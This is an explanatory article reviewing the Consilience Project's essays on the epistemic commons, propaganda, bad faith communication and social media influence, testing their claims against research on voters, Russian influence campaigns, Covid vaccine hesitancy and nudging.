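# The Consilience Project's essays on the epistemic commons, propaganda and bad faith communication

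## What is the epistemic commons, and why do the essays say democracy depends on it?

The Consilience Project is an online publication of the Civilization Research Institute, a US nonprofit that studies risks to civilisation. It opened in early 2021, and its most public figure is the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger. The project's subject is "sensemaking", or working out, alone or with others, what is true and what matters before deciding what to do. Its *Executive Summary*, written before the launch, described the goal as a cultural movement towards better sensemaking, better public dialogue and more civic virtue, which the founders regarded as the foundations of a working democracy.

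On *Currents 030* (2021), an episode of The Jim Rutt Show podcast from shortly after the launch, Schmachtenberger described three kinds of article. Foundation essays set out social theory. Situational assessments apply it to current affairs, such as China building infrastructure in East Africa. "MetaNews" articles reconstruct how a polarised news story spread. The first examined the rumour that someone had planted pallets of bricks at the George Floyd protests of 2020 to provoke violence. The team worked through a couple of thousand news articles and still left some questions open.

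The articles have no bylines. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* gives four reasons: readers have to engage with the content rather than the author's reputation, writers can be candid without fear for their careers, nobody gains by writing for popularity, and the whole team has reason to support every piece. The Project is funded by donations and refuses advertising, paywalls, the sale of readers' data and conditional gifts. The founders also meant it to be temporary. Schmachtenberger told The Jim Rutt Show that it would close after five years and publish a post-mortem on itself, because an organisation that depends on a problem has an incentive not to solve it.

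Publication slowed well before that. Sloww's *Consilience Project Synthesis* counted 18 articles in the first year, and a directory entry, Second Renaissance's *The Consilience Project*, gives the Project's dates as 2021 to 2022. The Project no longer publishes on a regular schedule, though it still plans to add related pieces. Its parent, the Civilization Research Institute, has moved on to a broader subject. The Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) argues that humanity's past successes at solving problems are not an adequate precedent for the catastrophic risks it now faces.

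### From good decisions to self-government

The other essays rest on "Democracy and the Epistemic Commons", which P2P Foundation's *Epistemic Commons* dates to 27 February 2021. It begins with one person making one choice. To choose well, the person needs accurate information about how the world works and how the choice will change it. No one can process all the available information, so people rely on tools for deciding what is relevant, what is accurate and which plans are likely to fail. The Consilience Project calls the measure of how well these tools work "epistemics".

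Firms, agencies and governments need good epistemics too, but they differ in who needs to understand the world well. An absolute monarchy such as Saudi Arabia can function if the king and the court do. A party-state such as China needs the party's leaders and recruits to do so. In a democracy, everyone has a say in decisions, so sensemaking has to work across the whole public. This depends on the epistemic commons, the widely trusted norms, processes and institutions through which a public comes to accept some claims as true. The Project's glossary also includes the public and private places where people try to understand shared issues together, and describes the commons as a resource that everyone uses and shapes.

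The Project then lists three things that happen to a democracy when this commons fails. It governs badly, because voters pick the wrong problems and the wrong leaders and cannot tell afterwards which policies failed. It loses legitimacy, because people cannot really consent to what they do not understand. It also loses its protection against concentrated power. People with power can use it to get more, and with enough of it they can capture courts, elections and civil services, so the last safeguard is an attentive public. The point about consent would hold even for a democracy that governed well by luck. The other two are predictions about actual states, so historical evidence could contradict them.

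The essay's positive example is the European and American culture of the 17th and 18th centuries, with its cafés, its salons and the "Republic of Letters", a dense correspondence among scholars and statesmen. The Project says the American experiment grew out of this correspondence. The essay's cautionary examples are the Weimar Republic, the Second Spanish Republic and, more recently, Bosnia, Afghanistan and Iraq, all places that received democratic institutions without the culture to use them.

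These cases are weak evidence. Weimar Germany had thousands of newspapers, near-universal literacy and perhaps the best universities in the world. It had also lost a war and gone through hyperinflation, and by early 1932 some six million people were unemployed. A military rising with German and Italian help brought down the Spanish Republic. The essay also leaves out cases that point against its claim. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies under occupation, after years of dictatorship and total propaganda. India held its first general election in 1951–52, when its census counted fewer than one person in five as literate, and it has voted governments out ever since. A culture of reasoned debate may well help a democracy last, but a list of failures that had other sufficient causes doesn't establish the essay's claim that every vibrant democracy in history had such a culture.

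The Project names the institutions it thinks have failed in the present-day United States. Local newspapers have collapsed while national news conglomerates have grown larger and more partisan. Universities have split into a few elite winners and many losers. Broadcast politics rewards representatives who seek publicity, and social media selects what people see by rules they cannot inspect. The essay is vague about the causes, suggesting economic instability, inequality, partisanship or "a simple decline in civic virtue". Two companion essays explain the mechanism more fully.

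### Complexity, and two ways of giving up on learning

"Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century", also from 2021, argues that the matters a public must judge have become too complex for the institutions that explain them. It borrows the ecological philosopher Timothy Morton's term "hyperobjects" for things so large, long-lasting and tangled that people know them only through scientific instruments and never completely. The main example is the ocean, which people knew for millennia through fishing and sailing. Oceanographers now describe it through sensor networks and models of acidity, nitrogen, microplastics and stored carbon, and as their tools improve, they can say more precisely what they do not know. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, they could make only educated guesses about its long-term effects.

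The essay takes the idea of a "risk society" from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. Modern states earned their authority by predicting and controlling things, but their successes produced side effects that nobody can predict or control, such as nuclear waste that stays dangerous for up to a million years or climate losses that no insurer can price. Ordinary people cannot see these risks and depend on experts, whom they meet through the media. The media need a clear story, so they present one expert account as the consensus. A counter-account then draws support from the uncertainty the first one left out, and an open scientific question becomes a fight between two camps.

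The essay argues that people respond with either epistemic nihilism or epistemic hubris. The Consilience Project's glossary entry *Epistemic Nihilism* defines nihilism as a diffuse feeling that nothing can really be known, so that every claim of truth looks like a move in a struggle for power. Epistemic hubris is unwarranted certainty, often borrowed from science or from one's own group. Individuals and whole cultures swing between the two, which can look alike from outside. A hubristic person says "the science is settled" and believes it, while a nihilist says it because it works. Neither can learn, because the hubristic person is already certain and the nihilist thinks there is nothing to know. The Project's alternative is epistemic humility, a readiness to act on one's beliefs while staying open to correction.

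This is a persuasive description of how public arguments go wrong, and anyone who followed the Covid debates will recognise it, but it is less useful as a guide to any particular dispute. The Project grants that some science is settled but offers no way to tell which, and it counts climate change among the hyperobjects, where uncertainty is supposed to be inherent. Yet in its 2021 report the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human warming of the planet "unequivocal", while giving a range of 2.5 to 4°C for the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Being unsure of that figure is compatible with being sure that humans are warming the planet. A reader who took the essay's lesson to be "doubt more" would wrongly doubt that humans are the cause, the same kind of mistake the tobacco industry spent decades encouraging about smoking and cancer.

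### Who gets an argument heard

The second companion essay, the Consilience Project's *Where Arguments Come From*, explains how interest groups influence which arguments reach the public. To change what people believe or do, these groups must offer them reasons, which intellectuals produce. The groups therefore give jobs, interviews and book deals to intellectuals whose arguments suit them. In the Project's view, outright selling out is rare. More often, a writer drifts, without noticing, towards what a sympathetic backer likes to hear. The writer's motives hardly affect the outcome, because arguments spread when they serve somebody with resources and otherwise fade. For example, many people conclude that copyright lasts too long, but the idea gets little attention because no organised group stands to gain from shortening it.

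The essay's most familiar case is the Laffer curve. In 1974 the economist Arthur Laffer sketched for Donald Rumsfeld, Dick Cheney and the columnist Jude Wanniski the idea that beyond some point higher tax rates bring in less revenue. Wanniski wrote it up, and the Reagan administration later used it to justify tax cuts. Modern Monetary Theory, which holds that governments can normally pay their bills by creating money, spent about two decades on the fringe until Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took it up in 2019. The process also happens when people mean well. The scientists who publicised "nuclear winter" in 1983 wanted to prevent a war, and they presented a plausible hypothesis as though it were proven.

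The Project counts 2,203 think tanks in the United States in 2020 and treats them as the clearest example of the pattern. It also admits that many campaigns fail, which matters because a list of ideas that became famous with powerful backing cannot show how much the backing contributed. Public persuasion may not be the main way think tanks gain influence. *How Think Tanks Drive Polarization and Policy*, from the Niskanen Center, itself a think tank, stresses that think tanks supply the executive branch with ideological staff, which gives them power without having to change public opinion.

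The essay closes by advising readers to ask why someone paid for, wrote and broadcast any article they read. These questions are hard to answer for the Project's own articles, which have no named authors. The site lists its team, and Samo Burja, who founded the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 034*) that he had contributed to the democracy essay. The public copy of a US charity's tax filing, however, does not normally name its donors. Anonymity protects writers from their own side's anger, as the Project intends, but it also removes some of the evidence that the Project tells readers to look for.

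### What can run out

The word "commons" suggests a shared pasture. In Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", each herder gains by adding a cow, but all of them share the harm to the pasture, and the grass disappears. Facts aren't used up in this way. A million people can learn the boiling point of water without making that fact less available to the next person. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for her work on commons, made subtractability, the degree to which one person's use leaves less for others, central to her classification of goods. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), she and Charlotte Hess noted that knowledge usually isn't subtractable.

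For the metaphor to work, then, something else must be running out. Attention does, since an hour spent on a hoax is gone. Trust does too, and it fits Hardin's logic well. A newspaper that prints a profitable falsehood keeps the profit, while the loss of credibility spreads to every honest newspaper. Shared procedures, such as accepting a vote count or a court's finding when one's own side loses, weaken as each refusal makes the next one easier. Unlike grass, though, trust and procedures grow with use when people honour them, and they can disappear through neglect. Pollution is a closer comparison than overgrazing, and the Project sometimes uses it.

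Ostrom's larger finding was that Hardin's tragedy is not inevitable. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation systems that their users had managed for centuries. They succeeded through clear boundaries, rules that the users could change, monitoring, and penalties that began small. The groups she studied ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people. A national public has no clear boundary, and a country with free speech cannot expel people who damage the epistemic commons. Her conditions fit smaller groups within the public much better, such as a scientific field, a court or the editors of Wikipedia. On The Jim Rutt Show, Burja gave mathematics as his example of a healthy community, where few people can produce a given proof but many can check it. If Ostrom is a guide, the epistemic commons is more a collection of separate,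 bounded communities than a single resource shared by everyone, and the question for a democracy is whether outsiders have good reason to trust what those communities produce.

### Was it ever healthy?

The Project describes a decline, so it needs a starting point when things were better. Burja raised this difficulty himself when he said that the essay asks what democracy is supposed to be and whether anyone has ever seen it. Jose Ramos, whom P2P Foundation quotes alongside the Project, uses "epistemic commons" for something that does not exist yet, a hoped-for successor to the industrial public sphere.

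Research on voters gives little support to the idea that the public used to be well informed. In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used American surveys from the 1950s, when newspapers were trusted and three networks dominated television. He classed about 2.5 per cent of the public as ideologues, meaning people who actively judged parties on an abstract scale such as left to right, and another 9 per cent as near-ideologues. When interviewers put the same questions to the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, many answers changed as if at random. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions explained much of this instability. But in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Larry Bartels concluded that most people vote from group loyalty, and that swing voters punish governments for things no government controls. In their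 best-known example, Woodrow Wilson's vote fell by about three points in New Jersey's beach counties after the shark attacks of 1916. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall have since disputed the shark result, but the case for group loyalty does not depend on it.

Trust in government and the media, however, really has fallen. In 1964, 77 per cent of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time; in 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 17 per cent did. Gallup found that 72 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976, and 28 per cent in 2025. Trust in science has fallen much less than the essay's word "plummeted" suggests. Pew found that 76 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in 2024, down from 87 per cent early in the pandemic.

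So Americans of the 1950s and 1960s trusted more but, as far as anyone can measure, didn't understand more. The Project's definition makes this hard to see because it includes "widely trusted" in what makes a commons healthy, so any fall in trust counts as damage. Some of the old trust was mistaken. The 77 per cent figure dates from the year Congress authorised force in Vietnam, partly because of a reported second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that never took place.

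Epistemic democrats, who defend democracy on the ground that it tends to reach good decisions, have a reply to Converse that also supports the Project's case. Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a crowd can be wise even when its members are not. She relies partly on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better of two options, and the voters err independently, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99 per cent. If each voter's chance is only 45 per cent, the larger group is almost certainly wrong. Independence matters just as much, because when a thousand voters all take their error from one source, their majority is no more likely to be right than a single voter.

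This gives the Project a better argument than the one it makes. A democracy needs voters who do slightly better than chance and whose mistakes do not all point the same way. Propaganda or a shared news feed can destroy both conditions without making anyone less educated. A democracy does not need a public of experts, and has never had one. The argument also implies that the three-network era, when most of the country heard the same version of events, was not healthy for democracy.

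Elizabeth Anderson thinks the theorem leaves out too much, especially discussion and the chance to correct a bad decision. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* she prefers John Dewey's picture of democracy as a continuing experiment, in which people affected by a policy report what it did to them and the public tries again. Her test case is community forestry groups in South Asia, which managed a literal commons. They made worse decisions because they excluded women, who did much of the gathering and knew things about the forest that the men in charge did not. The American public of 1964 had more trust than today's but a similar defect, because across much of the South it kept Black citizens, who knew best what segregation did, from voting.

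## How do the essays say propaganda and bad faith destroy shared reasoning?

In 2021 the Project ran a three-part series on information warfare. The first part, "It's a MAD Information War", borrows the Cold War idea of mutually assured destruction, in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have destroyed both. It argues that manipulation has reached the same point. Governments and parties that compete to manipulate each other's publics keep improving their methods, which ends in the collapse of the epistemic commons, when nobody believes anybody and people can no longer use language to cooperate. This harms rulers too, because a government with a large propaganda apparatus has to rely on officials who deceive for a living, experts who grew up with its propaganda, and foreign sources that are also lying to it. The essay partly blames this for Stalin's paranoid last years and for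 the fall of the Soviet Union.

The nuclear comparison fails on deterrence, which requires attribution and a credible reply. Each superpower could see where a missile came from and had submarines that would survive to retaliate. Tracing a troll farm can take months, and the Project itself says that the war is "camouflaged" and has many players, down to a town in North Macedonia that made money by flooding the United States with fake news. Replying in kind is also unattractive, because a democracy that spreads falsehoods in Russia must compete with a government that controls most of the news there, and its own citizens learn to distrust their government. Since the harm builds up over years, no single act clearly calls for retaliation.

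The first side to lie in an information war often gains from it, unlike the first side to strike in a nuclear standoff, so fear of shared ruin won't restrain anyone by itself. The Project proposes that rivals agree to put aside their strongest weapons, but this would be harder to carry out than the nuclear comparison suggests. Nuclear treaties relied on satellites that could count missile silos, and nobody can count fake accounts that way.

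### Russian accounts and bots in 2016

The Consilience Project supports its alarm with estimates that, in the 2016 US election, Americans shared Russian propaganda on social media hundreds of millions of times and bots probably produced almost a fifth of their discussion on Twitter. Both estimates measure activity, not whether it persuaded anyone.

The first figure looks much too high. The best-known Russian troll farm was the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg. Using data the platforms gave the US Senate, Philip Howard's team at Oxford counted about 31 million shares of the agency's Facebook posts between 2015 and 2017. Twitter did report 288 million for the autumn of 2016, but those were views, not shares.

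*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) measured persuasion by comparing the amount of Russian material in the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans with changes in each person's views. It drew on surveys of the same people in April 2016 and just before the election, and on how they said they voted. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Donald Trump, received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

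Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their views of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Their central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even a 0.78-point shift towards Trump among users would come to less than 0.2 points across the electorate. Hillary Clinton lost Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, both of which she needed to win, by more than 0.7 points each.

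The study is observational and covers only Twitter posts, so it cannot show what effect the hacking had. Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, and WikiLeaks published them. The Project wrongly says that Podesta's emails were published on DCLeaks, a site the Russians had set up. Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues in *Cyberwar* (2018) that news coverage of the leaks probably helped Trump win, though nobody has measured the effect directly.

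Later campaigns show little sign of being more persuasive. In 2024, documents were leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that ran cloned versions of *Le Monde*, *Der Spiegel* and other newspapers. The political scientist Thomas Rid concluded from them that the firm had exaggerated its success to its funders in the Kremlin. The Project says the CIA and the KGB also exaggerated their success to their own governments during the Cold War.

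A campaign can also work through the reaction it provokes, as Eady and colleagues point out. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The response to the videos stopped the election, regardless of how many votes they changed. The Project admits that exposing propaganda can also spread the general suspicion that some propagandists want.

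The bot estimate matches a 2016 paper by Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara, who classed about 400,000 accounts as bots and attributed to them roughly a fifth of the tweets in a sample about the election. They used software that scores how automated an account looks, which can be badly misleading when bots are rare. If 5 per cent of accounts are bots, and the software catches nine in ten of them but also flags one human in ten, about two-thirds of the accounts it flags are human. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil checked flagged accounts by hand and found hardly any bots. They also reported that in 2018 a later version of the tool had flagged nearly half the members of Congress on Twitter. Its developers replied that researchers should not treat a single score as conclusive. The true share in 2016 remains unknown.

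### Propaganda, education and true statements

Effects this small don't fit the description of a weapon of mass destruction. The Project's reply is that trolls are only the most obvious propagandists. *Education, Propaganda, and How to Tell the Difference*, the second part of the series (also titled "We Don't Make Propaganda! They Do!"), argues that most modern propaganda consists of partial truths that established institutions repeat for years, slowly changing people's outlook and habits.

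The essay defines propaganda as any media product deliberately designed and distributed, by or for a political group, to cause political action. "Media product" includes parades, monuments and museums. Changing people's ideas is only a means to that action, which matters most because someone who has marched or voted with a group is easier for that group to reach next time. Advertising fits the same definition, with a company in place of the political group and a purchase in place of the political action. The Project then sorts propaganda into five pairs of types. The vertical and horizontal pair, and the idea of preparatory propaganda, come from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul.

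| Pair | What separates the two | The Project's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Overt and covert | Whether the audience knows that it is propaganda and who made it | The "Uncle Sam" recruiting poster; the CIA's secret support for student groups |
| Deceitful and truthful but misleading | Whether the statements are false | Fake messages in 2020 about a national lockdown; Nazi reports of real lies by Allied governments |
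| Vertical and horizontal | Whether it comes from an authority or spreads among ordinary people | Troll farms; Jimi Hendrix playing the US anthem at Woodstock |
| Preparatory and campaign | Whether it builds up symbols and moods or uses them to get a particular action | US school reforms after Sputnik, which prepared the ground for later campaigns |
| Conscious and unconscious | Whether it appeals to beliefs openly or works unnoticed | A presidential inauguration; MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme |

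Some of these examples fall outside the definition. Nobody designed Hendrix's performance for a political group, and MKUltra was a programme of drug and interrogation experiments, not a media product. The definition also covers every honest election leaflet, so readers can't use it alone to decide what to object to.

Propaganda and education both start from an epistemic asymmetry, in which one party knows more than the other, and their content may be identical. The essay distinguishes them by whether the party who knows more wants to close the gap. A good teacher does, and expects the student eventually to check the teacher's work. A propagandist wants to keep the gap open, and so withholds the full sources and avoids having to answer for the message.

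This is a better test than asking whether a message is true, but applying it strictly would mean condemning too much. A patient who takes a cardiologist's advice will never become a cardiologist, and neither of them expects that. In any society with specialists, most gaps in knowledge will remain. A layperson can reasonably ask that someone competent and independent be able to check the expert.

"How to Mislead with Facts" describes three ways to mislead people without saying anything false. The first is to remove a fact from its context, for instance by reporting a study's result without its margin of error. The second is to pick the facts that suit a conclusion and leave out the rest. The third is to describe a fact in emotional terms, such as "groundbreaking" or "damning", before the audience has had a chance to interpret it. Fact-checkers usually test only whether a statement is accurate,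 and their approval can make a misleading argument more convincing.

A study of material about Covid vaccines on Facebook in early 2021 supports the Project on this point. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used survey experiments to estimate how the material affected people's willingness to get vaccinated. False stories flagged by fact-checkers had a larger effect on each person who saw them, but many more people saw accurate articles with alarming headlines. The researchers estimated that the accurate articles' total effect was 46 times as large, Disabled World reports. One widely seen headline, in the *Chicago Tribune*, was about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. Nothing suggests that the newspaper wanted to discourage vaccination, but a true headline written to attract readers can mislead people as effectively as a planned campaign.

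### The Covid vaccines as a test case

The Consilience Project applies its own test for propaganda to the Covid vaccination campaign. It says two "uncontested" facts tipped the campaign towards propaganda, and adds a finding about who was refusing the vaccines.

The first fact, that only the drug companies can see the raw trial data, is wrong about the main US regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives data on individual trial participants and analyses them itself. The claim was largely right about outside scientists. In January 2022 editors of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, complained that Pfizer would not consider requests for such data until 2025. When a group of doctors and academics sued for the FDA's file on the Pfizer vaccine, the agency offered to release 500 pages a month, which would have taken decades, but a judge ordered it to release 55,000 a month.

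The second is that manufacturers don't have to answer for a vaccine that fails or causes injury. This is close to the law. Under the PREP Act of 2005, the health secretary can protect companies and others from claims for loss over emergency medicines, except in cases of "willful misconduct" (Federal Register, 2024). Injured people can apply to a federal compensation programme, but mctlaw (2026), a law firm, explains that the health department decides each claim internally, pays nothing for pain and suffering, and faces no review by a court. Some states have instead sued over the companies' marketing. A federal judge dismissed a Texas case against Pfizer in 2024, and Kyrylenko (2026), in *Florida Sues Pfizer, Accusing It of Covid Vaccine Deception and Profiteering*, reports that Florida has since sued too.

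The Project's best point about Covid concerns liability. When faulty polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories paralysed children in 1955, a jury made the company pay even though it found no negligence. Still, legal immunity doesn't show that the advice to get vaccinated was unsound, or that health officials wanted to keep the public ignorant, and the Project's test depends on intention.

The finding about refusal was that people with PhDs were the most hesitant, which the Project attributes at least partly to the asymmetries in public discussion of the vaccines. It matches the first version of a survey of Facebook users, *Time trends and factors related to COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy from January-May 2021*, which King, Rubinstein and colleagues posted in July 2021. They later noticed that, among the fewer than 1 per cent of respondents who chose to describe their own gender, 28 per cent claimed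 a doctorate and many had written political slogans or jokes such as "Apache Helicopter". The revised paper, *Time trends, factors associated with, and reasons for COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, dropped this group.

That removed about 4,000 of the 530,000 responses for May. If 28 per cent of those claimed doctorates, about 1,100 dubious answers had been mixed with about 10,000 others, enough to distort the result for a small category. In the final version, King and colleagues found that 14.6 per cent of people with doctorates were hesitant, compared with 20.3 per cent of those with no more than a high-school education and 7.8 per cent of those with a master's degree. Doctorate holders were somewhat more hesitant than other graduates, but not the most hesitant group. The COVID States Project, a separate series of surveys, found that people with graduate degrees became one of the groups least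 likely to believe false claims about the vaccines. The Consilience Project had, presumably in good faith, repeated a finding without stating the limits of its method, the first error that "How to Mislead with Facts" describes.

### The consensus that propaganda helped to make

The third part of the series, "The End of Propaganda", explains where modern propaganda methods came from. It starts with the Committee on Public Information, which the journalist George Creel ran for the US government during the First World War. Creel recruited teachers, preachers, advertisers and academics, and sent newspapers so much official material each day that they came to depend on it. Vigilantes attacked people who seemed unenthusiastic about the war, and killed at least one.

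Edward Bernays, who had worked for the committee, took its methods into business and founded the field of public relations. He reasoned that people are irrational and the public can't take in complex truths, so an "intelligent minority" has to guide opinion, and that it is better to do this with information than by force. The essay groups the journalist Walter Lippmann with Bernays, against the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that "propaganda for democracy" was a contradiction and wanted schools and newspapers to equip people to judge for themselves. This grouping is unfair to Lippmann, who had criticised wartime propaganda and wanted independent experts to keep officials informed. The historian Michael Schudson has argued that later writers largely invented the "Lippmann–Dewey debate".

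According to the Project, centralized propaganda campaigns like Creel's worked for most of the 20th century but now backfire, creating more opposition the harder a government pushes. Anyone with a phone can answer an official message, and platforms that sell attention spread the answer just as widely. People also know they can easily find other figures and explanations online.

The essay draws too sharp a contrast between then and now. Creel had the help of the Espionage and Sedition Acts, under which the government prosecuted about 2,000 people, and no opinion polls recorded what the rest privately thought. Some of the unity the essay credits to propaganda may have come from fear. Broadcast propaganda could also backfire. In a 2015 study of German radio, Maja Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts increased antisemitism where it was already common and reduced it where it had been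 rare. The Covid campaign did not simply fail, either. King and colleagues found that vaccine hesitancy in the United States fell from 25.4 per cent in January 2021 to 16.6 per cent in May. Most of the change came from people who had said "probably not", while the share saying "definitely not" hardly moved and the gap between strongly pro-Trump counties and the rest grew slightly. The survey doesn't show how much of this was due to the campaign, but it fits a milder version of the Project's claim, in which official messages still persuade the undecided but not committed opponents.

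This history also complicates the Project's larger argument. The Project says the propaganda campaigns of both world wars, the Cold War and the polio vaccine brought the country together, so the methods it condemns helped produce the consensus it regrets losing. Its solution, taken from Dewey, is to replace propaganda with education, which the internet could now make practical on a large scale. This position is consistent, but it means building something new, since the old consensus depended partly on people having nowhere else to get information.

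### How distrust feeds itself

"The Endgames of Bad Faith Communication", from February 2022, is about how citizens talk to each other. It defines good faith communication as discourse that aims at mutual understanding and increases people's faith in communicating. Bad faith communication aims at a result, such as agreement or "likes", whether or not people understand each other, and it reduces that faith. The essay lists 16 bad faith strategies, including straw men, moving the goalposts, and burying a simple point under complicated information.

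The spiral begins when each camp decides that the other can't be trusted. Engaging honestly then looks naive, or even wrong, because it lends respectability to dangerous people. Each refusal to do so confirms the other camp's suspicions. As people lose the ability to settle disputes by talking, the Project expects either violence between citizens or a government that imposes order by censorship and force.

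A simple game shows how reasonable people could end up acting in bad faith. The game isn't from the essays, and its numbers are only illustrative. Two camps each choose good or bad faith. If both choose good faith, they get 3 points each, and if both choose bad faith, they get 1 each. If only one chooses bad faith, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Bad faith gets a camp one more point whatever the other camp does, so in a single round both choose it and get 1 point each instead of 3.

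Real camps meet repeatedly. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a point in the next round, and suppose that each camp stays honest until the other cheats and then never trusts it again. Staying honest brings 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, which equals 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more, so even fairly short-sighted camps should stay honest.

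Honesty is harder to sustain when cheating can be disguised. If the other camp detects each act of cheating with probability q, and otherwise behaves as before, honesty requires δ to be at least 1/(1 + 2q). The threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2 if a camp catches half of all cheating, and to about 0.83 if it catches one act in ten. False accusations also do damage. If there is a 5 per cent chance in each round that one camp mistakes honesty for cheating, the chance that good faith survives 20 rounds is only about 36 per cent. The Project says that people can fake every sign of good faith and disguise every sign of bad faith, so both kinds of mistake are likely. Outsiders can also cause them, as when Russian trolls posed as Black American activists through an account called Blacktivist.

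Permanent distrust is a poor rule when people make mistakes, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that strategies which forgive some apparent cheating do better. Outside checks also help, because they make cheating easier to detect without requiring either side to trust the other. In the talks that led to Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the Ulster Unionists refused to speak directly to Sinn Féin, so the two parties negotiated through intermediaries under an American chairman, George Mitchell. An independent commission later verified that the IRA had put its weapons beyond use.

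## Does social media coerce its users, as the essays claim?

The game in which two camps slide into bad faith assumes that each camp chooses what to do. The Consilience Project questions that assumption in "Social Media Enables Undue Influence", the fourth paper in its propaganda series. It argues that social media has crossed from persuasion into coercion, so that many people's opinions and choices are no longer their own. It means this literally: "Under certain conditions, these technologies do exert undue influence."

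In law, undue influence is pressure that overcomes a person's free will. Courts mostly use the idea to undo wills, gifts and contracts, for example when a carer isolates a dying man and persuades him to leave her his house. Under California's statute, judges must consider the victim's vulnerability, the other person's authority and tactics, and whether the result was fair. The Project instead takes its definition from psychologists who studied prison camps and cults, and treats the legal term as a formal name for "brainwashing". Courts examine what one identifiable person did to another, whereas the Project's claim covers whole populations and so needs much broader evidence.

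### From television to the phone

The Project starts by comparing phones with television. A television stayed in one place and showed programmes at fixed times, so people could easily get away from it, but they carry their phones everywhere. Broadcasters learned about their audiences from surveys and focus groups, whereas platforms record what each user looks at, types and visits, and use this to give each person a different feed. Television viewers also couldn't see or answer each other, while social media users face approval or ridicule from friends and strangers. The Project considers this social pressure the most profound change.

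These differences are real, but the historical evidence that broadcasts can take over people's minds is poor. The paper's opening example is Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which supposedly caused panic across New Jersey. The media scholars Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio, greatly exaggerated the panic. A ratings company that telephoned 5,000 households that evening found only 2 per cent listening to Welles. The Project adds that a repeat in Ecuador a year later led to a riot and 21 deaths. That riot happened in February 1949, more than ten years later, and some accounts count only six dead. Radio Quito had passed the play off as news, and a crowd burned down its building after learning of the trick. These are cases of deception rather than mind control, because the frightened listeners believed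 what sounded like a bulletin from a source they trusted.

Facebook's research on voting, which the Project mentions in passing, gives a better idea of what social pressure can do. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with the faces of friends who had already clicked "I Voted". Robert Bond and colleagues checked public voting records and found that these users were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no reminder. They estimated that the reminder led to 340,000 extra votes, including votes by the users' friends. An effect on about one person in 250 is too small to call coercion, though it could decide a close election.

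The paper also objects to "nudging", in which governments or companies change how they present a choice to influence what people choose. It accepts honest warnings on cigarette packets, but calls a nudge coercive when changing behaviour matters more than giving accurate information. That ethical line is reasonable, but most nudges are too weak to override anyone's will. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos pooled 126 trials by two US "nudge units", covering 23 million people, and found that the average nudge led an extra 1.4 in every 100 people to do what the unit wanted.

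### Companies that act like governments

The Consilience Project's companion essay *How Big Tech Is Reshaping Governance* explains why platforms want this kind of influence. Most users pay nothing, so platforms earn their money from advertisers, who pay more when a platform can predict and change what people do. This takes data, and people supply more data the longer they stay. The platform's software therefore favours whatever holds attention. The Project calls this business model attention capture, and thinks that misinformation, intrigue and partisan anger hold attention best.

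In the Project's account, users are more like citizens who diligently keep their own official records than like customers. The companies sort them into types, steer their behaviour, and influence which news and experts they see. The Project concludes that social media companies have "privatized the public sphere" and taken over some functions of government, in pursuit of profit. Facebook claimed 2.8 billion monthly users in 2020, and no newspaper ever chose the news for so many people. But unlike a government, Facebook cannot tax or imprison them. The Project also expects social media to tend towards monopoly, yet TikTok, which launched outside China only in 2017, took so much attention from Facebook and Instagram that both copied its format.

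According to the Project, China's government understood the danger before Western governments did. From November 2020 it stopped the stock market launch of the finance company Ant Group, investigated Ant's parent Alibaba, and restricted data collection and monopolistic behaviour. The Project sees this as an attack on what lets technology companies compete with governments. A rule in force since March 2022 supports that reading, as it requires platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Other motives explain much of the rest. Regulators stopped Ant's launch days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them, and they acted against the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. The Chinese state also collects vast amounts of data itself. The Project acknowledges that China used the internet to strengthen its system of control, which makes the crackdown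 a poor model for protecting public debate.

### Prison camps, cults and the courts

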